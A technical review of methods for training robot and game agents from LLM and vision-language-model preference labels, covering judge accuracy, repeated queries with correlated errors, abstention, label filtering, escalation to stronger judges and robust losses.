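Direct reward helped at judge accuracies of 54.7% and 75.3% but did harm at three accuracies in between, so accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a judge's labels are safe to use as a direct reward. Shaping was never worse than the task reward, but learning was slower and less dependable in the three kitchen tasks (Light Switch, Top Burner and Microwave) than in Button Press and Window Open, even though judge accuracy was higher in the kitchen tasks. The kitchen tasks are also harder to explore and were judged by a different model, so this comparison can't show how much accuracy contributed.

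Average accuracy can also hide very informative answers. In Window Open, the judge's accuracy was 54.7%, and it preferred the second image in 9,361 of 10,000 comparisons, regardless of their order. These figures imply that it was right about 90% of the time when it chose the first image, but only about 52% of the time when it chose the second. Because the training pairs come in random order, the preference for the second image largely cancels out, and the few informative answers remain. In Drawer Open, the judge's accuracy was only seven points lower, at 47.7%, and its bias was nearly the same, but fewer than 40% of its choices of the first image were right.

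### Where a minimum accuracy might lie

In Lin and colleagues' experiments on Lock and MultiLock, training failed when the judge's accuracy on a single query was 65% and succeeded when it was 89%, so the minimum accuracy needed is somewhere between the two. Measured by the score model's accuracy, the range is 74% to 96%. The experiments can't narrow this range because no judge fell within it. The range also doesn't apply to every maze, since training in NoLock did not collapse with a judge at 69%.

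The 60% accuracy at which labels began to help in the door task isn't directly comparable to the maze results, because the robot also received the task reward and the labels only had to speed up its learning. In the mazes, the learned scores were the agent's main source of information about the goal, so they had to guide it all the way there. The errors in the door task were also random and spread evenly over all pairs, which makes them the easiest kind for a score model to average out. A real judge with 60% accuracy might get the same kind of pair wrong every time.

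Which pairs the judge ranks wrongly may matter more than how many. Lin and colleagues measured accuracy on randomly sampled steps, and most random steps in a maze are ordinary movements. Suppose the agent picks up a key or opens a door in 2% of them. A judge that ranked all of these wrongly and everything else correctly would have an accuracy of 98%, the same as GPT-4 in Lock, but its rankings would penalise the steps the agent needs to reach the goal. A judge that was often wrong about movements in open space but always right about keys and doors would have a lower accuracy and might still train a better policy.

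## Asking the judge the same question several times

Training on one answer per pair from either Mixtral or Llama-3 8B did not produce a working policy in the mazes with locked doors. Lin and colleagues therefore ask the judge about each pair several times and train the score model on all the answers. This can average out errors that change from one query to the next, but not errors that recur, so its value depends on which kind a weak judge mostly makes.

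### From repeated answers to a confidence

Each query contains the same prompt and the same two states, and the judge does not see its earlier answers. If the temperature is above 0, the judge may reason differently each time and give a different yes-or-no answer. Lin and colleagues do not report the temperature they used. The shares of answers for each state are the confidences that weight the two rankings in the loss.

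A majority vote would keep only the more common answer. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, its errors are independent, and it is asked twice about every pair. Both answers are right on 64% of pairs, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on 32%. A majority vote has to break these ties at random, so the second query leaves its accuracy at 80%. Confidence weighting instead pulls the scores of a tied pair together, so that step earns little or no potential-difference reward. This reduces the share of pairs that push the scores the wrong way from 20% to 4%, but it also reduces the share that push them the right way from 80% to 64%.

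### How quickly a majority improves

Suppose that each answer is right with probability q, independently of the others. For an odd number n of answers, the majority is right with probability

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of right answers, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers are right. With q = 0.6 and five answers, exactly three are right 34.6% of the time, four 25.9% and all five 7.8%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. Nine answers raise this to 73%. Matching the 89% that Llama-3 70B achieved in Lock with a single answer would take roughly 35 answers per pair. The majority's accuracy rises much faster with a better judge. At q = 0.8, five answers give a correct majority 94% of the time.

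The size of the majority is informative too. At q = 0.6, a 6–4 split in favour of the right state is 2.25 times as likely as a 6–4 split in favour of the wrong one. For an 8–2 split, the ratio is about 11. It therefore makes sense that confidence weighting gives larger score differences to larger majorities.

### Simulated judges

Lin and colleagues tested the method in MultiLock with artificial errors. They made several copies of a dataset of correct rankings and reversed a random share of the rankings in each copy, so that the copies stood in for repeated answers from one judge. They varied the accuracy of a single answer from 60 to 90% and the number of answers per pair from one to ten, and trained three policies for each combination.

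Policies trained with the potential-difference reward gradually improved as the judge gave more answers per pair. When the judge was highly accurate, two answers could be enough for fast learning. When it was 60% accurate, policies trained on one answer per pair had an average return of about 0, while those trained on ten came close to the best possible return.

In their work on teams, Lin and colleagues ran a similar test with four answers per pair, at 70% and 80% accuracy. They again trained three policies for each condition. Using four answers improved learning in all three tasks, most in Two-Switch. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the researchers' own ranking rule, which was imperfect in Victim-Rubble.

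The table sets some of these results beside the splits that the binomial formula predicts.

| Accuracy of one answer | Answers per pair | Most answers right | Tied | Most answers wrong | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 60% | – | 40% | MultiLock: return of about 0 |
| 60% | 10 | 63% | 20% | 17% | MultiLock: almost the best return |
| 70% | 1 | 70% | – | 30% | Two-Switch: failed |
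| 70% | 4 | 65% | 26% | 8% | Two-Switch: some useful policies |
| 80% | 4 | 82% | 15% | 3% | Two-Switch: best possible return |

Ten answers at 60% accuracy were enough, even though most of the answers were wrong on one pair in six. About two thirds of those wrong majorities are 6–4 splits, which produce only small score differences. The score model can also average over similar pairs, where other majorities are right.

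These simulations are a weaker test of uncertainty-aware rewards than they appear, because the simulated judge is equally accurate on every pair. With enough answers, every split approaches 60–40, and every correct step gets the same small score difference in the right direction. The policy then succeeds because averaging has removed the errors. Since no pair is harder for the judge than any other, the experiment can't show whether it helps to withhold reward on difficult pairs.

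If the benefit comes from averaging, direct reward should improve too, because it uses the same score model. Lin's thesis plots direct-reward policies for the same accuracies and numbers of answers, but neither the thesis nor the paper discusses those curves. The written results therefore support asking repeatedly, but do not show how much the potential-difference reward contributed.

### A judge that repeats its mistakes

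Both simulations reverse rankings separately in each copy, so the errors are independent by construction. Suppose instead that a judge with the same 60% accuracy is always wrong on the same 40% of pairs. Ten queries about a pair then return the same answer ten times, and the majority is right on 60% of pairs, as it was with one query. The confidence is 1 on every pair, so it can't be used to identify the wrong rankings. Ten queries also produce the same score model as one, because the average loss over ten identical answers equals the loss on one of them.

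Repetition can even lower accuracy, because voting makes the judge's usual answer to each pair more likely, whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half, which again averages 60%. A majority of nine answers is almost always right on the first half but only 10% of the time on the second, so overall accuracy falls to 55%.

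Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a formula that covers the cases in between. Each question has its own probability of a right answer, which they draw from a beta distribution with parameters

α = p · (1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p) · (1/ρ − 1)

Here p is the judge's average accuracy, and ρ is the correlation between errors in repeated answers to the same question. As ρ approaches 0, every question has the same probability p, which is the independent case. As ρ approaches 1, the judge is always right on some questions and always wrong on the others. For a judge with 60% accuracy, the formula gives these results for a majority of five:

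| Error correlation ρ | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68.3% |
| 0.3 | 62.6% |
| 0.7 | 60.3% |
| 0.95 | 60.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes more than two thirds of the gain.

### How far one model's errors recur

Yang and colleagues estimated ρ by sampling text judges repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, it was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. At values this high, the table shows almost no gain from asking five times. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 46.3% with one answer, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, but with only 419 examples these differences could be due to chance. Predictions of majority-vote accuracy on LLMBar were typically off by about 8 points when they assumed independent answers and by less than one point when they used the formula with ρ.

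*The Coin Flip Judge?*, which found less stable verdicts at a temperature of 1, also estimated how many answers are needed for a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 answers. The estimate was 11 on average and 15 for the least stable questions. Eleven answers therefore reliably show the verdict the judge gives most often, but that verdict may be wrong.

Some errors do not vary at all. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when 15 sampled answers all have the same wrong meaning as the model's default answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports that a common detector that looks for variation in meaning scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Larger models made at least as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones.

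Voting has a good reputation partly because of mathematics problems, where wrong answers can scatter over many values and the right one may win with less than half of the votes. State ranking lacks this advantage because it has only two possible answers, so all wrong answers are the same. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models and found that reasoning reduces the scatter. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with the reasoning mode on. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, and voting gained about the same fraction of the possible improvement in mathematics either way.

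Althoubi tried seven voting methods that give more weight to answers with signs of confidence, such as a high probability under the model. Across 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, none beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests.

All of these measurements concern text. Lin and colleagues do not report how correlated a judge's errors were when it ranked the same states repeatedly, or how accurate their judges' majority answers were. Their policies improved when they asked Mixtral each question five times, which suggests that its answers varied on some pairs, since identical answers would have left the score model unchanged.

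### Changing the order, the wording or the model

If a judge repeats its mistakes when asked the same question, the question can be varied. The most clearly useful change is to swap the two states in half of the queries, so that the answers of a judge that always prefers the second state cancel out. The resulting tie does not show which state is better, but it exposes uncertainty that a consistent wrong answer would have hidden. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so part of the earlier agreement had come from the options' positions.

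Swapping is less straightforward with Lin and colleagues' yes-or-no prompt, because the swapped question is about the reverse step, which may be impossible in a maze. Asking which of two states is closer to the goal avoids this problem.

Rewording the prompt can change verdicts without making errors independent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases, although the test covered only ten questions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran five small open-weight models with two prompts each, one asking for a direct comparison and the other for ratings first. On RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot answers, judges with different prompts shared their errors just as much as judges with the same prompt.

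Different models do bring some independence. A formula from survey statistics converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

The ten judges of Hossain and colleagues had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, five answers from a single judge with ρ = 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent answers. Effective votes measure independent information and do not predict accuracy. With the direct prompt, a majority vote among five different small models was right on 70.5% of 400 RewardBench pairs, compared with an average of 66% for the individual models. Five independent judges with 66% accuracy would have reached 78%.

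Frontier judges share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The errors of frontier models and small open models were much less correlated, at 0.07. A panel of six frontier and five small models was slightly more accurate than the six frontier models alone (91.5% against 90.0%), but less accurate than the best three (93.3%). Adding judges with independent errors helps less when those judges are much less accurate.

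*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same limit with nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, on items that 100 people had each labelled. The nine models' votes were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, and their majority was 8 to 22 points less accurate than it would have been with nine independent votes. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one dataset and clearly better on the other two. On the first dataset, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with almost 100% if the votes had been independent. Changing the prompt or temperature made little difference.

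Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 pairs on which another kind of model had been confidently wrong. They repeated its error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. One possible explanation given in the paper is that the written criterion clearly favored one answer and the label favored the other. A maze has objectively correct rankings, so this explanation would apply there only if the prompt described the task badly.

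### Five answers on one pair, or one answer on five pairs

Instead of answering again on an old pair, the judge could answer on a new one. If its errors are independent and the new pairs are similar to the old one, both choices give the score model much the same information, because it averages over similar pairs anyway. In NoLock, Mixtral's single answers were correct 76% of the time, and this averaging already brought the score model to 89%. The majority of five independent answers per pair would have been correct 91% of the time, but would have required five times as many answers.

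New pairs also show the score model more of the environment, and they can average out an error tied to the details of one pair, which repetition can't do. But if the judge misunderstands what keys are for, it will make the same mistake on the new pairs. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) gives an example of this limit from comparisons of AI systems. It counted how many verdicts a judge needed before its win rate favoured the same system as human votes did. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of 23 system pairs. GPT-6 Luna failed to match the human votes on 16 of the 23 pairs at any sample size tested, because its win rate favoured the other system or stayed too close to even.

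Repetition makes more sense when new pairs are hard to obtain, as with a physical robot, or when the score model would memorise single answers. It also measures the judge's uncertainty about a particular pair, which a researcher needs in order to discard doubtful labels. Several answers to one prompt can also take less computation than the same number of answers to different prompts, because the model processes the prompt only once.

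Lin and colleagues do not compare the two choices using the same number of answers in either paper or in the thesis. Their repeated-query runs always use more. In Lock, for example, asking Mixtral five times about 2,200 pairs took 11,000 answers, while their main single-query experiment used 3,500. The simulations have the same problem, since ten copies of a dataset contain ten times as many labels as one. Simulated labels would make a fair test easy to run. One score model would get 6,000 MultiLock pairs with five answers each, and another would get 30,000 pairs with one answer each. Both would be run once with independent errors and once with errors that recur.

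## Abstaining, discarding labels and calling on a better judge

Asking the judge the same question several times can show where it is unsure, but this takes a lot of computation and misses the mistakes it makes every time. Researchers working with video games and robot arms have tried other methods. Some let the judge decline to choose. Others compare each label with what the score model has learned from the rest, and if the two disagree, they discard the label or ask a better judge. A few keep the labels as they are and change the training so that wrong labels do less harm.

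### Letting the judge decline

To reduce noise from mistaken labels, Klissarov and colleagues let Llama 2 answer "none" when it compared NetHack messages for *Motif*. In one example, the model preferred a message about a staircase and a helmet to "It's solid stone." When it compared "It's solid stone" with an empty message, it answered "none" because neither showed any progress.

For a pair with the answer none, the loss is

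loss = −ln √( P(a preferred to b) · P(b preferred to a) )

The square root puts a factor of ½ in front of each logarithm, so a single "none" has the same effect as an even split of repeated answers. The researchers assigned "none" without asking the judge when the two messages were identical, which happened in roughly 5 to 10% of cases. If they found no valid answer in the judge's text after a second request, they dropped the pair. They did not train an agent without the "none" option, so they did not measure its benefit.

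Abstention only works if the judge detects its own uncertainty, and small judges often don't. For each task, Müller and Kudenko ran 10,000 test comparisons, covering every ordered pair of 100 images, including each image paired with itself, and allowed the judge to decline. In Button Press and Window Open, the Ovis2 model never declined, so it picked a winner even when both images were the same. In Drawer Open, where it was no better than chance, it declined 98 of the 10,000 comparisons.

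Qwen3-VL declined on 6 to 7% of comparisons in the kitchen tasks. Müller and Kudenko observe that each model declined less often on tasks where it was more accurate, and suggest using the number of refusals as a sign of label quality. The pattern holds across Ovis2's four tasks, but Qwen3-VL declined more often in Microwave, where it was most accurate, than in Top Burner. Tu and colleagues found that GPT-4o called more pairs equal than GPT-4o-mini did, which also suggests that weaker judges may be the least likely to abstain.

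### Cutting off low scores and paying less for repeats

*Motif* has a further safeguard, which acts on the scores after training. Klissarov and colleagues normalise the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then compute the reward for a message m as

reward(m) = score(m) / N(m)³ if score(m) is at least the median, and 0 otherwise

Here N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The second appearance earns an eighth of the first reward, and the third a twenty-seventh. Even if the message repeated forever, the total would be only 1.2 times the first reward, so an agent gains little by returning to an overrated message. This removes the main danger of direct reward in the corridor example.

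The researchers varied both parts on the task of maximising the game's score. Performance held up across a wide range of cut-offs and exponents, but the agent failed when they removed the division by counts. The judge had rated handling armour and weapons highly, which is sensible in NetHack, but the agent's set of actions did not allow it, so the agent got stuck in loops trying to do it.

Neither part measures the judge's uncertainty. If the judge's answers about a message are random, the message wins about half of its comparisons, so its score is near the average, which normalisation has already set close to zero. The cut-off mainly removes the penalties for low-scoring messages. Some of those penalties were correct, such as the one for kicking a kitten, but Klissarov and colleagues accept this loss of meaning to reduce noise. Errors that raise a score pass through the cut-off. For example,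 the judge tended to prefer longer messages, and "It's a wall" was among the messages with the highest scores.

### Whether to keep the ties

*Motif* trains on the pairs that its judge called equal, but Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, got better results by leaving such pairs out. In their method, PLARE, Google's Gemini model compares 10,000 pairs of short robot-arm recordings, using three images from each. Training then makes the actions in the preferred recording more probable relative to those in the other, without a score model. To test the effect of ties, they trained four policies per task with the tied pairs and four without them.

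| Task | Pairs that Gemini called equal | Success rate with ties | Success rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 3.0% | 80.0% | 82.1% |
| Sweep Into | 11.4% | 62.0% | 65.5% |
| Plate Slide | 35.5% | 51.1% | 56.3% |
| Door Open | 10.3% | 69.5% | 70.9% |

The gains are no larger than the variation between runs (about 3 to 8 points), but they appear in all four tasks, and the largest is in the task with the most ties.

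This does not contradict *Motif*, because Klissarov and colleagues argue for letting the judge decline instead of forcing it to guess, and PLARE also lets it decline. The designs differ only in what they do with the pair afterwards. The better choice depends on whether "equal" means equally good or only that the judge could not tell which was better. Christiano and colleagues had already let their human raters make this distinction. Two identical game messages are equally good, but two robot recordings may differ in ways that three small images don't show. Training on the label "equal" then teaches the policy to make the actions in both recordings about equally likely, even if one was clearly better.

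Letting a judge decline also does not remove the errors it makes when it gives a definite label. About 20 to 30% of Gemini's definite labels were wrong. In Drawer Open, it declined on only 3% of pairs, by calling them equal, and was wrong on 30% of the others. In Plate Slide, where it declined most often, 81% of its definite labels were correct, against about 70% in the other tasks. This would be expected if it declined on the hard pairs, but four tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

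### Suspecting labels that the score model contradicts

When a judge gives a definite but wrong answer, the score model may still reveal the error. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called PrefVLM, with a judge that needs very little compute. The judge is LIV, a model that measures how closely an image matches a text. For each stretch of behaviour, the judge adds up the similarity between the task description and each image, and it prefers the stretch with the higher total. LIV does not generate text and has no temperature, so repeating a query would only return the same answer.

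PrefVLM adapts a filter from an earlier method called RIME. The filter works because neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. In the earlier example of ten similar steps towards a key, the judge ranked eight correctly. Early in training, the score model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on all ten. The loss is then 0.22 on each correct label and 1.61 on each wrong one, so the wrong labels stand out as suspect.

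The threshold follows from the same reasoning. Suppose the loss on trusted labels is never above ρ. The score model then gives each of them a probability of at least e^(−ρ). If the label were reversed, its probability would be at most 1 − e^(−ρ), and its loss would be at least

−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

With ρ = 0.22, this gives a threshold of 1.61, equal to the loss on the wrong labels in the example. The filter adds a margin that shrinks as training goes on, because the policy keeps reaching new states on which even correct labels may have a high loss. Labels with a loss below the threshold stay in the training data. If the loss is above a second, much higher threshold, the filter reverses the label, and training uses the opposite answer. A follow-up to PrefVLM by the same group sets this second threshold so that the filter reverses a label only when the score model gives the judge's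 answer a probability below 1 in 1,000.

The filter works only if the score model has already learned the right pattern. If the judge ranks eight of the ten steps wrongly, the score model learns the wrong direction, and the filter removes the two correct labels because they have the highest loss. If the score model has trained long enough to memorise every label, all the losses are low and the filter finds nothing to remove.

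Ghosh and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied the filter to LIV's labels and used no human labels. LIV's labels alone had not produced a successful policy, and filtering them did not significantly improve the results. They explain that the score model had already learned a poor reward from the wrong labels, and that filtering by its predictions amplified the errors.

### Three score models that filter for one another

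A score model that filters its own training data tends to reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses tri-teaching, which trains three score models with different initial weights and data orders. Each model computes its loss on a batch of labelled pairs and selects the 60% with the smallest loss. The second model trains on the first model's selection, the third on the second's, and the first on the third's.

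They tested it on MetaWorld tasks. The labels came from a program that knew the correct ones and reversed a fixed share of them at random. In Hammer, with 40% of the labels wrong, about 80% of the selected labels were correct. Out of every 100 labels, the models kept about 48 correct ones and 12 wrong ones, and discarded about 12 correct ones and 28 wrong ones. Letting each score model filter labels for itself also helped, but less.

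In Button Press at the same error rate, training without a filter failed completely, and tri-teaching raised the success rate to about 40%. Adding one expert demonstration of the task raised it to about 90%. The policy first learns to imitate the demonstration and keeps imitating it during part of the later training. This does not correct any labels, but it gives the policy some guidance free of judging errors.

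Random reversals are the easiest errors to filter, so the test with a real judge matters more. Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled 36.4% of pairs wrongly in Drawer Open. Policies trained on its labels succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with one demonstration, while TREND reached about 90%. In the other two tasks, up to half of the labels were wrong, and TREND performed as poorly as the method without a filter. At that error rate, a score model has no correct majority to learn from.

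The share of labels to keep is also hard to choose. Huang and colleagues found that results worsened when it was too high or too low, and they suggest matching it to the estimated share of correct labels. In the experiments with 40% of labels wrong, keeping 60% was right. To estimate a new judge's accuracy, a researcher would first need a set of pairs with known answers.

### Sending doubtful pairs to a better judge

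The full version of PrefVLM supplements the filter with human labels, which do not share the judge's errors. Labels between the two thresholds are too suspect to keep but not suspect enough to reverse, so PrefVLM randomly picks as many of these pairs as its budget allows and has a human label them.

The human labels train both the score model and two small layers added on top of LIV to improve it as a judge. LIV also learns to predict which action led from one image to the next. Without this prediction task, the success rate rose at first and then fell, because the human labels came from an early, poor policy and LIV did not generalise to the better behaviour that followed.

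Across five MetaWorld tasks, PrefVLM did as well with 1,000 human labels as PEBBLE, an earlier method that relies only on human labels, did with 2,000. PrefVLM did worse when it chose pairs for human labelling at random instead of using the filter, but it still beat PEBBLE with the same number of labels. Finding the doubtful pairs therefore explains only part of the reduction in human labels, and the rest must come from LIV's own labels and from improving LIV.

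The follow-up, *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to eight tasks and names it ROVED. The better judge, called the oracle, can be a human or a large vision-language model. Training begins with 250 oracle labels, so the score model has some reliable information before it filters anything. Every 3,000 steps, the method draws 128 new pairs for LIV to label and may send up to 32 uncertain ones to the oracle.

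| Comparison | Labels from the better judge | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| PrefVLM and PEBBLE, five tasks | 1,000 instead of 2,000 | 50% |
| ROVED and PEBBLE, most tasks | Varies by task | 50% |
| ROVED and PEBBLE, Button Press | Varies by task | 63.5% |
| ROVED and PEBBLE, Sweep Into | Varies by task | 66.6% |
| ROVED and PEBBLE, Drawer Open | Varies by task | 80% |
| ROVED with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle | 10,000 instead of 20,000 | 50% |

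The comparison used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle and RL-VLM-F, which sends every pair to the large model, as the baseline. Each Gemini query took about five seconds, so avoiding 10,000 queries saves about 14 hours if they run one after another. LIV takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair.

Reusing an improved judge saves more labels. After adapting LIV to one task, Ghosh and colleagues needed 75 to 90% fewer oracle labels than PEBBLE on a related task, in the best case 2,500 instead of 25,000. These figures seem to leave out the labels used for the first task.

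Escalation can correct a systematic error, because the oracle's labels contain information that the judge lacks, but only if the method sends the oracle the pairs that the error affects. If LIV and the score model agree on a wrong answer, the loss is low, the label counts as clean, and the method does not send the pair to the oracle. The 250 initial labels reduce this risk only for the kinds of pairs they cover. Occasionally sending the oracle a pair on which the two agree would be a way to look for such errors with few extra queries.

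The oracle also has to make different mistakes from the judge. Hossain and colleagues found that, on text, the errors of small open models and frontier models were almost uncorrelated, which is encouraging. Passing a pair from one frontier model to another would probably correct fewer mistakes.

### Making wrong labels less harmful

Some methods make no attempt to find the wrong labels. One option is to replace the cross-entropy loss with the mean absolute error, which for a pair with a definite label is

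loss = 1 − P(the judge's answer)

The absolute error can never exceed 1. Suppose the score model has learned to score state b 5 points above state a, but one label favours a. The cross-entropy loss on that label is about 5, and it pushes the scores back about 150 times as hard as the absolute error does. Under the absolute error, an isolated wrong label therefore does little to undo what the model has learned from many correct ones.

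The price becomes clear when the judge answers repeatedly. Let c again be the share of answers that favour b, and p the probability that the score model gives to b. The average absolute error is

c·(1 − p) + (1 − c)·p = c − (2c − 1)·p

Whenever c is above 0.5, this falls steadily as p rises, so the best p is 1, which no finite score difference can reach. When the judge's answers split seven to three, cross-entropy settles at a score difference of 0.85, but the absolute error keeps pushing the scores apart as if all ten answers had agreed, only more slowly. It acts like a majority vote and, given enough training, erases the information that Lin and colleagues use to shrink rewards on uncertain pairs. Anyone who queries the judge repeatedly to measure its confidence should probably avoid this loss.

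Experimental results with the absolute error are mixed. Luu and colleagues adopted it when they modified an existing rating method, and it brought a larger improvement than any of their other changes. Müller and Kudenko tried it with pairwise labels in four MetaWorld tasks and found no improvement over cross-entropy.

Müller and Kudenko suspect that Ovis2's preference for the second image is responsible, because it produces contradictory labels that largely cancel out under cross-entropy. The formula above suggests that the absolute error helps little in this case, because its pull also vanishes as c approaches 0.5. It helps most when a few wrong labels contradict a clear majority. Wrong scores also do less harm under potential-based shaping than under direct reward, so a robust loss has less to improve.

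Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual labels. PLARE has no score model, so it applies dropout to the policy. Luu and colleagues tried four dropout rates, again with four policies for each setting.

| Task | Accuracy of labels | Success at 10% dropout | At 25% | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
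| Drawer Open | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.1% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Sweep Into | 69.4% | 63.0% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Plate Slide | 80.7% | 54.5% | 56.3% | 58.7% | 54.0% |
| Door Open | 70.0% | 67.2% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 62.2% |

The results don't support well the researchers' view that the best dropout rate differs between tasks because the amount of label noise does. Drawer Open and Door Open have equally accurate labels but different best rates. Drawer Open and Plate Slide have the same best rate, though their label accuracy differs by more than ten points. Many of the differences are also within the variation between runs. The comparison has no run without dropout, so it can't show how much dropout helps.

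Wrong labels still lowered success rates, even with ties removed and the best dropout rate for each task. PLARE succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the same training method with correct labels. The largest gap was in Sweep Into, where PLARE succeeded 65.5% of the time and training with correct labels succeeded 84%.

### The designs compared

The table also includes Lin and colleagues' confidence weighting for comparison. Escalation is the only listed design that gets new rankings from a source other than the original judge.

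| Design | Signal of doubt | Action | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence weighting | Repeated answers disagree | Shrinks the score difference | Errors that vary between queries |
| Third answer, kept as a tie (*Motif*) | The judge declines to choose | Pulls the two scores together | Guesses on pairs that the judge recognises as equal or unclear |
| Third answer, pair dropped (PLARE, VLM-PBRS, TREND) | The judge declines to choose | Leaves the pair out | The same guesses, without treating doubt as equality |
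| Cut-off and counts (*Motif*) | None; acts on low scores and repeated messages | Sets low scores to zero and pays less for repeats | Noise among low scores; limits the gain from an overrated message |
| Loss-based filter (PrefVLM without human labels) | The score model contradicts the label | Drops or reverses the label | Isolated errors among mostly correct labels |
| Tri-teaching (TREND) | Another score model has a high loss on the label | Drops the label | Isolated errors, including some that a single score model would confirm |
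| Escalation (PrefVLM, ROVED) | The score model moderately contradicts the label | Asks a human or a stronger model | Random errors, and systematic ones if the score model disagrees with the judge |
| Absolute error loss | None | Limits the pull of each label | Errors that a majority of similar labels contradicts |
| Dropout (PLARE) | None | Makes single labels harder to memorise | Isolated errors |

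## Whether weaker judges gain most from uncertainty-aware rewards

Researchers tested most of the methods above with only one judge, so their results can't show which judges benefit most. Lin and colleagues describe their approach as "particularly well-suited" to smaller, specialised models, and write that models such as Mixtral "benefit more from our approach" because they rank states less accurately than GPT-4.

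This is a claim about how a gain varies between judges. For any one judge,

gain = return of the policy with the uncertainty-aware design − return of the policy without it

and the claim is that the gain is larger when the judge is weaker. Showing that one weak judge gains something is only half of the evidence, because a frontier judge might gain just as much from the same treatment. A proper test would take at least two judges, ask both about the same pairs in the same environment, and train policies on one answer per pair and on several. To show that the weakest judges gain *most*, it would need three or more judges, since the largest gain could go to one in the middle.

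The design's repeated queries and potential-difference reward can each help separately, so a full test would combine each number of queries with both the potential-difference reward and direct reward. Lin and colleagues ran all four combinations, but only for Mixtral.

### Repeated queries to real judges

| Judge | Answers per pair | Environments | Effect of the extra answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 5 | NoLock, Lock, Inverted Pendulum, Reacher | Faster learning and higher return in all four |
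| Llama-3.1 70B, quantised | 2 | Two-Switch, Victim-Rubble | Faster and steadier learning |
| Llama-3.1 70B, quantised | 2 | Pistonball | About the same as with one answer |
| Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B, GPT-4 | 1 | The three mazes and three robot tasks | Not tested |
| Llama-3.1 8B, GPT-4o | 1 | The three team tasks | Not tested |

For the Mixtral test, Lin and colleagues used 1,800 pairs in NoLock, 2,200 in Lock and 1,000 in each robot task, and trained five policies per condition. The potential-difference reward with five answers per pair gave the fastest learning and the highest return in every environment. The improvement was largest in Lock, where Mixtral's single answers had not been enough to train a working policy. The paper shows these results only as learning curves, without numbers that a later study of another judge could compare with its own.

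In the same test, the potential-difference reward also beat direct reward when Mixtral answered only once. A single answer gives no measure of uncertainty, so that advantage probably comes from the other properties of score differences. Any judge, weak or strong, would then get some of the benefit that Lin and colleagues attribute to handling uncertainty.

The test left out MultiLock and Hopper, the two environments where the claim was most likely to fail. Mixtral ranked fewer pairs correctly in MultiLock than in any other maze. In Hopper, direct reward did better with the weaker judges, and if Mixtral consistently ranked faster movement higher there, its five answers would mostly have repeated that ranking. Lin and colleagues don't say why they left these environments out.

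In the later work on teams, Lin and colleagues asked the quantised Llama-3.1 70B twice about each pair and trained three policies per task. In Two-Switch, where learning from single answers had been slow, a second answer was enough to make the policies outperform all the baselines, including those trained on hand-designed rewards. In Victim-Rubble, single answers had already produced the best possible return, so a second could only make learning faster or steadier. In Pistonball, the second answer made little difference.

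For this one judge, the gain depended on how much room each task left for improvement. Llama-3.1 8B in Two-Switch had the most room, because its single answers produced no useful policy. Lin and colleagues write that more queries could help there too, but they did not try it. Doing so would have tested their claim most directly, and with 4,400 pairs in Two-Switch, it would have taken only another 4,400 queries to a small model.

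### Little room to improve, or a better fit

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 ranks states so well in their environments that it has "limited room for improvement". This leaves two explanations for why a weak judge might gain more, with different practical consequences.

One explanation is a ceiling effect. A judge that makes almost no errors can't gain much from any method of handling errors, so the comparison with GPT-4 is weak evidence about this method. The other explanation is that the method fits the errors of small models especially well. This would be true if small models mostly changed their answers when wrong, while frontier models mostly repeated their mistakes.

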